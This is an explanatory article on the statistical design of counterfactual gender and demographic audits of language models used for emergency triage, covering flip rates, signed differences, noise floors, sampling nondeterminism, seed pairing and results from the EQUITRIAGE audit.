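# Statistical design of counterfactual demographic audits for small decision disparities

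## What a counterfactual audit of a triage model measures

A counterfactual demographic audit tests whether a model's decisions depend on the patient's demographic group. The auditor gives the model the same clinical case several times, changing only the patient's stated or implied group, and compares the decisions. The models considered here are large language models, which produce text in response to a written prompt. Hospitals have begun to pilot them to help with emergency triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency.

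In an invented example, a vignette (a short written case) describes a 58-year-old man with chest pain. His heart rate is 96, his blood pressure 148/90, his breathing rate 18 and his oxygen saturation 97%, and he takes a drug for high blood pressure. The model assigns him level 2 on a five-level scale of urgency. A second version replaces "male" with "female" and the man's first name with a woman's, and changes no other words. The model assigns this version level 3, so the woman would wait longer in a crowded department. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. They follow the template that *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) filled in from the records of a Boston hospital.

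### The scale and the criterion

The scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of emergency departments in the United States use, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Level 1 is the most urgent. A nurse works through four questions in order:

- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
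- How many kinds of resources, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
- Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% sends the nurse back to consider a more urgent level.

The handbook's examples of level 2 include a patient who needs no immediate lifesaving treatment but has active chest pain that is "suspicious for acute coronary syndrome" (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart). Nurses must use judgement to decide whether the pain is suspicious. The handbook reports that nurses' accuracy on this second question is about 43%, and it cites earlier research on inaccurate triage of women with chest pain.

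ESI levels are ordered categories with no fixed distance between them, so the Emergency Nurses Association warns that averaging them isn't meaningful. Auditors can avoid this problem by reducing the scale to a yes-or-no decision. For example, *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) records whether the model assigned level 1 or 2, the two most urgent levels. "The decision" below means this unless a study counted differently.

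The accepted criterion for triage is clinical severity, meaning how ill the patient is now and how likely they are to deteriorate. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in its prompt. The model is told to rely on the clinical condition, danger signs, vital signs, examination findings and expected resource needs, and to ignore factors including race, language, insurance, housing and crowding in the department.

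A triage model's rankings can track severity closely and still differ between equally sick men and women. Sicker patients of both sexes may move up the queue, but women may have to be somewhat sicker than men to reach the same level. An audit for small disparities tests for this gap.

Some differences between groups have a clinical reason, and the auditor has to separate these from the rest beforehand. Young and Matthews left pregnancy, prostate and similar complaints out of their pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues fix in advance a register of the combinations of attribute and decision where medicine could justify a difference. There is little clinical reason to set a higher bar for women with chest pain. According to the handbook, cardiac events can appear as fatigue, nausea or weakness, and nurses should pay close attention to female patients.

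### The threshold model

Research on police searches supplied a precise way to describe unequal application. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) introduced the threshold test, which estimates how much suspicion officers required before they searched drivers of each race, and applied it to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina. The older method compared how often searches of each group succeeded, which can mislead because success rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) states that, under the threshold approach, a group that officers search at a lower threshold faces discrimination by definition. In triage, an urgent level is a benefit, so the group with the higher threshold is disadvantaged.

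An audit with vignettes is easier than a study of police records, because both versions of a vignette describe the same illness and the two groups therefore have identical distributions of severity. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to answer the objection that men who come to an emergency department may on average be sicker than women. Even if they are, the difference cannot produce a gap between two versions of one case.

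Suppose that severity runs from 0 to 100. The probability of the decision rises along an S-shaped curve, close to zero for trivial complaints and close to one for grave ones. A common formula for such a curve is

P(decision) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)/w))

where s is the severity of the case, t is the threshold at which the model grants the decision half the time, and w sets how gradual the rise is. A threshold shift is the difference between two groups in t. It moves the whole curve sideways and leaves its shape alone. The table uses invented values: a threshold of 50 for men and 52 for women, with w equal to 4.

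| Severity | Decision rate, men | Decision rate, women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 |
| 42 | 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.3 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 37.8% | 12.2 |
| 58 | 88.1% | 81.8% | 6.3 |
| 66 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 1.1 |
| 74 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

The same two-point shift lowers the curve for women by 12 percentage points in the middle of the scale and by almost nothing at severity 74, where the curve is nearly flat. A small shift affects results only on contested vignettes, those near the threshold. The average gap over a set of vignettes spread evenly from 0 to 100 is two percentage points, because the area between the two curves equals the size of the shift. An auditor who fills the set with cardiac arrests and sprained ankles will measure a smaller gap than one who chooses borderline cases.

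The rates in the table assume that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, where a run is one response to one prompt. The main source of this variation is a setting called temperature. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, scoring every candidate for the next piece. The software divides the scores by the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws a candidate at random. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the candidate with the top score, so repeated runs should agree, but Bellibatlu and colleagues still saw decisions change at temperature 0 with a model on a commercial server. When the runs do agree, each vignette has one fixed answer, and the curve instead shows the share of vignettes that get the decision among many with equal severity and different wording.

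Real audits show the flat ends of the curve. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 vignettes ten times each and recorded six decisions per vignette. For 75 of the 96 vignette-decision pairs, the decision was the same in all ten runs. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) used clear and ambiguous versions of anorexia cases. Ten model configurations diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, whatever the patient's group, and in 23.6% of the ambiguous ones, with large differences between groups.

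The closest evidence on triage comes from Guerra-Adames and colleagues, who found a negligible effect of sex at the most critical level and the largest effect at level 3. This pattern is consistent with a shifted threshold but does not prove it. A patient at level 1 has no more urgent level to move to, which alone limits the changes an auditor can observe there. The wording might also change the steepness of the curve, or move the threshold up for one complaint and down for another.

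### Flip rate and signed difference

The flip rate and the signed difference measure different things about the same pairs. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs whose two decisions differ, in either direction. The signed difference is the decision rate for one group minus the rate for the other on the same vignettes, here women minus men. The ten invented pairs below show one decision per version from each of two models. "Yes" means level 2 or higher urgency.

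| Pair | Model A, man | Model A, woman | Model B, man | Model B, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

Model A gives the man and the woman different decisions in pairs 4 to 7, a flip rate of 40%. Five men and five women get the decision, so its signed difference is zero. Model B flips only in pairs 4 and 5, a rate of 20%, but in both pairs the man gets the decision and the woman does not. Six men and four women get the decision, so the signed difference is −20 percentage points. Model A looks twice as bad when judged by flip rate, although only model B treats women worse as a group.

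If b is the number of pairs in which only the man gets the decision, c the number in which only the woman does, and n the total number of pairs, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the signed difference is (c − b)/n. The signed difference can never exceed the flip rate in absolute value, and it is often far smaller. On records from Bordeaux University Hospital, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that swapping the patient's sex changed the predicted level in 8.4% of pairs, while the net lean against women was 1.1 percentage points. On American records, the flip rate was more than three times as high, at 28.2%, but the net lean was only twice as large, at 2.2 points.

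Flips can also be few and mostly in one direction. Among the chest-pain pairs that Young and Matthews gave to DeepSeek-V3.1, the woman received the less urgent level in 91 flips and the man did in 10. They counted any change of level as a flip, including a move from 4 to 5, which would not count under the yes-or-no decision above.

A flip rate also includes changes unrelated to the patient's group. The noise floor is the share of pairs of runs of an identical prompt that produce different decisions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a formula linking it to the expected flip rate. The signed difference can miss disparities that run in opposite directions. If a model applies a higher threshold to women with chest pain and a lower one to women with abdominal pain, the two effects can cancel.

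### How to read a result from 400 pairs

Suppose an auditor runs both versions of 400 vignettes once each. The decisions differ in 40 pairs, called the discordant pairs. Only the man gets the decision in 26 of them, and only the woman does in the other 14. The flip rate is 10%, and the signed difference (woman minus man) is −3 percentage points.

Another 400 vignettes from the same source would give a somewhat different figure. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate typically varies across such samples. For paired decisions it is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, which is 1.6 points here. The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% *confidence interval* of −6.1 to +0.1 points. Intervals built this way contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 audits.

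The *McNemar test* sets aside the 360 pairs that agree and checks whether the other 40, the discordant pairs, go against one group more often than the other. If the patient's group makes no difference, each discordant pair is as likely to go against the man as against the woman, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 occurs about 8% of the time. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no true effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. This result is not significant by that standard, but that does not show that the model treats the groups alike.

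*Power* is the probability that a design gives a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. If the true difference is 3 points and a tenth of pairs are discordant, an audit of 400 pairs has a power of a little under one half, so two auditors could run the same sound design on the same model and reach opposite verdicts. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated probability, usually 80%. For this audit it is about 4.5 points, more than twice the average gap that the two-point threshold shift produced.

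An auditor who wants to show that a difference is negligible needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor chooses a margin too small to matter, say 2 points either way, and tests on each side whether the data rule out a difference beyond it. If each of the two tests has a 5% error rate, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval in the example runs from −5.6 to −0.4 points, so it extends well below the lower limit of −2. The audit has neither met the usual standard for a disparity nor shown that the disparity is negligible, and it needs more vignettes.

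Running the same vignettes more times is a poor substitute for adding vignettes, because the vignette is the independent unit. Ten runs of one prompt yield 45 pairs of runs to compare, but they all share one clinical story. The *bootstrap over vignettes* therefore resamples whole vignettes, each with all its runs. A computer draws 400 vignettes at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues had 4,320 comparisons for their main model but resampled only the 16 vignettes.

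With enough pairs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Guerra-Adames and colleagues analysed 72,444 French records, and their estimate of 1.1 points had an interval of 0.9 to 1.3. They also reported an average change in level of 0.011 on the five-level scale, which they judged unlikely to matter clinically for any individual patient. This average is open to the handbook's objection about ordered categories, but their caution about size also applies to the net lean.

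### What the changed words can establish

The two prompts in each pair differ only in their demographic wording, so if decisions across many pairs shift in one direction by more than chance can explain, the wording altered the decisions. McCalla and colleagues also attribute a difference within any single pair to the demographic change, which is valid only if the model answers an unchanged prompt the same way every time. Otherwise, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, attributing a change in one vignette to the wording requires repeated runs of both versions, while a directional test over many vignettes can work with one run of each.

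The design does not explain why the words had their effect. Young and Matthews changed the gender and the first name together in their main comparison, so the result measures their combined effect, and separating the two took further experiments. Even when only one word changes, the design cannot show whether the model learned a stereotype, a real clinical pattern or a chance pattern in its training text.

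The audit also does not observe what happens to patients. It leaves out what a triage nurse learns from seeing how a patient looks, breathes and walks, and from talking to relatives or the ambulance crew. Young and Matthews list these omissions and say they study the assignment of ESI levels from text, not triage itself. They nevertheless call bias in this setting a lower bound on bias in richer encounters. Their data cannot support that, because extra information, such as seeing that a patient is grey and sweating, could just as well shrink the effect of sex. The share of level 1 patients in their sample was also nearly three times the hospital's, so the sample's rates do not apply to an ordinary day's arrivals.

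Inferring effects on patients from differences between pairs is even harder for Guerra-Adames and colleagues, who trained their model to imitate the triage decisions in hospital records and used it to look for bias in those records. They describe the work as a sensitivity analysis. If their 1.1-point shift applied across France's 20.9 million annual emergency visits, women would receive about 110,000 additional less urgent assignments each year. They warn against reading this as a count of harmed patients, because nobody has shown that the shift occurs in bedside triage and the estimate doesn't include waiting times, treatments or outcomes.

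## Six clinical models re-run on unchanged cases

Some of the flips in a counterfactual audit would happen even if the auditor changed nothing. To find out how many, Bellibatlu and colleagues repeatedly ran six models on identical prompts in August and September 2026. They used FairMedAgent, their own software for testing clinical agents, which are models that work through a case in several steps and take an action at each.

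For every vignette the model answers five prompts in a fixed order. It assigns an ESI level, orders tests, reassesses the patient once the results are in, prescribes pain relief and writes the documentation. The software supplies the test results, and a given test on a given vignette always has the same result. The authors reduced the answers to six yes-or-no decisions:

- high acuity (ESI level 1 or 2)
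- admission to hospital
- escalation to intensive care
- any opioid, weak or strong
- controlled-substance caution, a flag on drugs with a risk of misuse
- referral

The study used 16 vignettes. Four were early drafts, and the other twelve covered a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case in each of four areas: triage, test ordering, medication and documentation. The patient description stayed the same throughout, so any difference between two runs of a vignette came from the model or the computers running it.

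A vignette's noise floor is the share of its 45 pairs of runs that give different answers. If k of the ten runs return yes, k(10 − k) pairs differ. The noise floor is zero when all ten answers are the same, 20% (9 of 45 pairs) for a 9–1 split, and 56% (25 of 45) for a 5–5 split.

### Noise floors by decision and by model

On the primary model, which the service labelled Claude Haiku 4.5, 374 of 4,320 pairs differed, a pooled floor of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The floor for individual decisions ranged from 2.2% to 17.9%.

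| Decision, primary model | Noise floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2.2% | 0 to 6.7% |
| Any opioid | 2.5% | 0 to 6.2% |
| Referral | 7.5% | 0 to 16.7% |
| High acuity | 7.6% | 0 to 17.1% |
| Admission | 14.2% | 5.1 to 24.2% |
| Controlled-substance caution | 17.9% | 6.4 to 29.6% |

Since 75 of the 96 vignette-decision pairs never varied, the remaining 21 account for the whole floor. For example, the model recommended admission in 64% of all runs. If every vignette had had the same 64% chance, 2 × 0.64 × 0.36, or 46%, of the pairs of runs on the same vignette would have differed. Only 14% did, because the answer varied often on a few vignettes and rarely on the rest.

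The study found no way to predict which vignettes would be contested. In a first set of four, the acuity decision changed in the vignettes whose numerical urgency score varied most between runs. In the full set of 16, the pattern reversed, and all 55 pairs with different acuity decisions came from the half with the steadier scores.

The other five models had pooled floors between 2.5% and 23.7%.

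| Model | Runs per vignette | Pooled floor | High-acuity floor | Noisiest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 10 | 8.7% | 7.6% | Controlled-substance caution |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 6 | 6.7% | 6.7% | Controlled-substance caution |
| Llama 3.1 8B (local) | 10 | 21.5% | 43.9% | High acuity |
| Mistral 7B (local) | 10 | 9.5% | 26.5% | High acuity |
| Qwen3 4B (local) | 10 | 2.5% | 0% | Controlled-substance caution |
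| Phi-3 Mini (local) | 10 | 23.7% | 31.0% | Referral |

The high-acuity column matters most for a triage audit. It comes from the first of the five prompts, so it contains no variation carried over from earlier steps. The admission floor, by contrast, includes the effects of any change in the ESI level or the tests ordered. When Llama 3.1 chose between urgent and less urgent levels, its floor was 43.9%, not far from the 50% expected from tossing a fair coin. Qwen3's floor of zero means that it repeated its answers, but they could all have been wrong.

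Model size did not predict the floor. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion, are at opposite ends of the range. The table is a poor guide to the models themselves because each ran at the default settings of the software that served it, but it does show that an auditor can't use a floor measured on another system.

### How the noise floor enters the flip rate

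For a yes-or-no decision, the noise floor and the flip rate are exactly related. Suppose an auditor runs the man's and woman's versions of one vignette once each, and the two runs are independent. Let p be the model's probability of a yes on the man's version, and q its probability of a yes on the woman's version.

The decisions differ if the man gets a yes and the woman a no, which has probability p(1 − q), or the other way round, which has probability q(1 − p). Adding these gives

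expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the man's version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the woman's version with probability 2q(1 − q). These are the noise floors of the two conditions, and their average is

average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

So the expected flip rate equals the average floor plus the square of the effect. If the patient's group makes no difference, p equals q and the flip rate equals the floor.

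Now suppose the model grants the decision to the man in 50% of runs and to the woman in 40%, an effect of 0.1. The expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%. The floors are 50% for the man and 48% for the woman, an average of 49%. The disparity of 10 percentage points therefore puts the flip rate one point above the average floor.

The two-point threshold shift from the previous section raises the flip rate even less. On vignettes spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average floor is 8.0%, the expected flip rate is about 8.2% and the signed difference is −2 points. An auditor who compared only the flip rate with the floor might well report that the model treats men and women alike, even though the signed difference is ten times the size of the 0.2-point excess in the flip rate.

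A flip rate inside the floor is therefore no evidence of fairness. The floor itself is also uncertain. With 16 vignettes, the interval around the primary model's pooled floor was six points wide, whereas an effect of 0.1 adds only one point to the flip rate. A flip rate clearly above the average floor implies that the demographic wording changed some decisions, but it does not show which group was disadvantaged. The gender-swap flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in the *EQUITRIAGE* audit therefore need both a floor and a signed difference beside them.

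The relation holds only if the auditor measures the floor under both conditions. In the next table, the effect stays at 0.1 while the two probabilities vary together.

| P(yes), man | P(yes), woman | Flip rate | Man's floor | Woman's floor | Flip rate minus average floor | Flip rate minus man's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 46% | 42% | 48% | +1 point | +4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 48% | +1 point | 0 |
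| 0.3 | 0.2 | 38% | 42% | 32% | +1 point | −4 points |

An auditor who re-ran only the man's version would overstate the excess in the top row and miss it in the middle one. In the bottom row, the flip rate is below the man's floor even though the woman is a third less likely to get the decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues re-ran only their reference patient, so they treat their few demographic comparisons as descriptive.

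They also simulated audits using the decision rates observed on the primary model. In one scenario, they raised one group's chance of a yes by 10 points on every vignette, capped at 100%. With 300 vignettes, the flip rate averaged 12.2% and the floor averaged 11.5%, a gap that few auditors would notice. The McNemar test on the same decisions, with one run per version, was significant in 94% of the simulated audits. Its power fell to 44% with 100 vignettes and to almost zero with 16. In another scenario, they raised the chance on half the vignettes and lowered it on the rest. The flip rate was nearly the same, but the McNemar test was significant in only 5% of audits of 300 vignettes, about what chance alone would produce. Detecting effects that cancel out requires repeated runs of both versions of each vignette.

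### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the main source of variation between runs, because one early random draw can lead the rest of the answer towards a different decision. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but the token scores can still change slightly from run to run.

The models' scores change when unchanged cases are re-run because computers round. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01, so the order of addition changes the answer. A language model's scores come from very long sums, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits.

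A shared server can add numbers in a different order depending on who else is using it, because it processes several requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the programs on the graphics processor divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user still sees variation because the same request lands in different batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that a prompt can produce different text at temperature 0 depending on whether the server handles it alone or with others.

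Such tiny differences matter when two candidates for a model's next word are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words.

The same researchers ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out its working before it answers), over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. But different text often led to the same result. The model's accuracy on that set had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the 12 combinations, and nine points on a harder set of only 30 problems. In a triage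 audit, the wording of answers should likewise vary more than the decisions.

Numerical noise probably affects the same vignettes as sampling noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared models' token probabilities across processors and batch sizes. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed.

One remedy is to calculate in 32-bit numbers, but this doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. They offer a less demanding hybrid that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Other engineers have written programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt them. Customers of hosted models usually cannot choose any of these options.

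### What temperature 0 removed

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their test at temperature 0 on the four local models, with five runs per vignette. The floor fell to zero for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3. It fell from 23.8% to 2.7% for Phi-3 Mini, and they have no explanation for the remaining 2.7%.

They could not set the temperature for the two Claude models, so they tested another hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, through the company Groq. At temperature 0, its runs still differed in 22 of 960 pairs, a floor of 2.3%, compared with about 10% at temperature 1. All the differences at temperature 0 were in referral and admission. The 400 calls returned 48 different "system fingerprints", which are labels for the server setup behind a response, so the calls probably did not all run on the same setup.

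The zeros on the local models came from a laptop running only this task. A companion study, *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested two local models with and without other traffic, sending each of several clinical prompts 20 times at temperature 0. With one request at a time, all 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting gave 20 identical answers. When other requests ran at the same time, four of the 12 gave differing answers. A hospital server that handles many clinicians at once resembles the busy condition.

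If the hospital's system samples its answers, an audit at temperature 0 removes most of the noise but tests a different policy. Suppose the decision rests on a single word, and under sampling the man gets a yes in 55% of runs and the woman in 45%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely word, so the man always gets a yes and the woman never does, and the gap grows from 10 points to 100. If the rates are instead 95% and 60%, both patients always get a yes at temperature 0, and the 35-point gap disappears. When the model reasons before it decides, temperature 0 follows only one of many possible lines of reasoning, which may not lead to the decision the model reaches most often under sampling.

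An audit should therefore use the same settings as the system it describes. If the hospital runs its model at temperature 0, the auditor should do the same but still measure the floor, as the results for Phi-3 Mini and gpt-oss-20b show.

### Majority voting over five runs

Another way to reduce noise is to run each prompt several times and keep the majority decision. To measure the effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues split each vignette's ten runs into two groups of five and checked whether the groups' majorities agreed, averaging over all 126 possible splits. The primary model's floor fell from 8.7% for single runs to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (interval 18% to 64%). Majority votes of three runs gave a floor of 6.3%. The reduction ranged from 8% to 47% among the local models, and for Mistral, at the low end, the interval included an increase.

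The arithmetic of voting explains why so much of the noise remains.

| P(yes) in one run | Floor, single runs | P(yes) by vote of five | Floor, votes of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 42% | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 48% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting makes answers more consistent on vignettes where the model already gave nearly the same answer every time, but it helps little where answers are most evenly split. On the primary model, 11 of the 21 variable vignette-decision pairs had yes rates between 30% and 70%. In simulations of pure sampling noise at the observed rates, the floor after votes of five averaged 4.8%, so sampling noise is enough to explain the observed 5.3%.

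Voting also distorts the effect the auditor wants to measure. A 10-point gap between 50% and 40% in single runs grows to 18 points after a vote of five, while a 5-point gap between 10% and 5% shrinks to less than one point. As with temperature 0, the result describes a different policy from the hospital's unless the hospital's system votes too. Averaging the five decisions for each version leaves the expected signed difference unchanged. Whether the extra runs are worth their cost depends on how many vignettes the same money would buy.

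### Pairing runs on the random seed

Software generates random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. An auditor can use the same seed for both versions of a vignette so that both get the same random draws.

Suppose a decision depends on one random number between 0 and 1, and is yes when the number falls below the patient's probability, which is 0.5 for the man and 0.4 for the woman. With separate draws, only the man gets a yes in 30% of pairs, and only the woman does in 20%. With a shared draw, the decisions differ only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.5, which happens in 10% of pairs and always favors the man. The signed difference is −10 points either way, but the shared draw removes the flips that cancel out.

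A model makes many random draws to produce a real answer. Once the two versions of an answer differ by a word, the same random numbers act on different probabilities, so the benefit of sharing them should fade as the answers get longer. Some hosted services also do not accept a seed.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested how much the method helps in practice. In November 2026 they asked models to rate pain and decide on opioids for patients who differed in race and sex. They divided the flip rate for pairs that shared a seed by the rate for pairs that did not, so a ratio below one suggests that pairing removed noise. The median ratio was 0.89 across 117 comparisons from 22 configurations that accepted a seed. This is weak evidence that pairing helps, because the median was 0.93 for two models that could not benefit,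 since they ignored or did not accept seeds.

There are large differences between configurations that the median does not show. The table shows some of these differences, along with the average answer length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

| Configuration | Served | Tokens per answer | Ratio, same seed to different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning off | Locally | 67 | 0.18 |
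| Llama 3.2 3B | Locally | 72 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Hosted | 72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Hosted | 56 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | Locally | 612 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Hosted | 1,326 | 1.00 |

Pairing cut the flip rate by more than four-fifths for one local model with short answers. It did not help any seeded configuration with reasoning switched on or set to high effort, which is consistent with paired answers diverging as they get longer. Length cannot be the only cause, since GPT-4.1 mini wrote the shortest answers in the table and also did not benefit. Its service may not reproduce the random draws reliably. Young and Matthews could have tested this directly by sending an identical prompt and seed twice, but they did not.

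Comparing a flip rate with a floor assumes independent runs, and runs paired on the seed are not independent. In one part of the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs of runs that had the same prompt and different seeds. When the patient's identity changed and the seed stayed the same, the decision changed in only 5.7% of pairs. The lower rate doesn't show that changing the patient made the model more consistent, because those runs shared a seed. With different seeds, identity changes gave a rate of 19.3%, which is the proper figure to compare with the 17.9% floor. An auditor measuring the floor also has to vary the seed, because repeated runs with one fixed seed only repeat a single draw wherever the seed works.

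### What sixteen vignettes can support

Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated the floor from four vignettes, and they say the result misled them. The pooled floor was 13.6%, two of the six decisions seemed never to vary, and the other four ranked differently than they later did with 16 vignettes. The researchers then drew subsets from the 16 vignettes in one random order. The pooled floor was 3.9% with four vignettes, 6.2% with eight, 9.4% with twelve and 8.7% with all 16. The estimate had not clearly settled, and more vignettes could still change it.

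An even smaller pilot nearly produced a false finding of disparity. It ran four vignettes once per version and compared six decisions on each. Changing the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes, altered 6 of the 24 decisions, but re-running the unchanged reference altered 5. The pilot also had a fault that was found later. The model had declined one of the reference prompts, which was reissued with extra wording, so the prescribing decisions compared prompts that differed in more than the patient.

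Sixteen vignettes provide little evidence about individual decisions. On the primary model, only the floors for admission and controlled-substance caution had intervals that excluded zero. The vignettes were chosen by design rather than sampled from real arrivals, so even the pooled figure applies to these cases and not to an emergency department as a whole.

Controlled-substance caution was the noisiest decision, and a vague question may explain part of its floor. The prompt gave no criteria for when caution was warranted, so the model may have interpreted the request differently from run to run. Without that decision, the primary model's pooled floor is 6.8%.

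The two Claude models were run through Claude Code, a tool for running agents, which did not allow the temperature to be set or seen. There was also no independent confirmation of which models had answered. The 8.7% therefore describes one service, at unrecorded settings, in August 2026. Because providers can update a model without changing its name, the paper recommends measuring the floor again whenever the service may have changed.

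## A gender audit of emergency triage on 9,346 pairs

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, May 2026) used almost 600 times as many vignettes as the noise-floor study, enough to detect small differences between women and men. But each model answered each version of a vignette only once per prompt, and the study re-ran unchanged vignettes on only one of its five models. One of its prompts happens to show the run-to-run variation of all five.

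### How the audit built its pairs

Young and Matthews drew 9,368 vignettes from records of about 407,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. The vignettes cover the five ESI levels and eight kinds of complaint, and each gives the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added a first name from a pool of 20 associated with the patient's gender and race.

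The second version of each vignette changes the gender and uses a new name drawn from the pool for the other gender and the same race. Excluding 22 vignettes with sex-specific complaints left 9,346 pairs.

Five models assigned ESI levels at temperature 0. Gemini 3 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek-V3.1 ran on a service called Ollama Cloud, and Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-4.1 Nano ran through another called OpenRouter. Each model answered under four prompts:

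- The baseline prompt asks for an ESI level and a brief justification.
- The step-by-step prompt asks the model to work through the complaint, vital signs and expected resources first.
- The fairness prompt tells the model to judge only clinical severity and to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The blind prompt is the baseline prompt with the patient's name, age and gender removed from the vignette.

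### Flip rate and direction under the baseline prompt

Young and Matthews measured the direction of the flips with a female-to-male undertriage ratio, which is the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level divided by the number that gave it to the man. A ratio of 1 means the flips were balanced. Estimating how many patients an imbalance affects requires both the ratio and the flip rate.

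DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped in 12.0% of pairs, or about 1,121, with 2.15 flips against women for every flip against men. That implies about 765 flips against women and 356 against men. The difference of 409 is 4.4% of all pairs, so the signed difference (women minus men) is −4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −5.1 to −3.7. The split is more than 12 standard errors from the even split expected if gender had no effect.

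The same calculation for any model is

signed difference = −flip rate × (r − 1)/(r + 1)

where r is the ratio. The last column below applies it to the published figures.

| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio (95% interval) | Signed difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | −0.5 |
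| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | +0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | +1.8 |

Nemotron flipped more than three times as often as DeepSeek, but its flips were nearly balanced, with about 1,960 against women and 2,130 against men. Nemotron would look far worse than DeepSeek if we compared only their flip rates.

The ratio can also be misleading. Nemotron and Gemini have signed differences of about the same size, although Nemotron's ratio (0.92) is closer to balance than Gemini's (1.34), because Nemotron's slight imbalance applies to many more flips. Mistral has the same ratio as Nemotron but less than a third of its signed difference.

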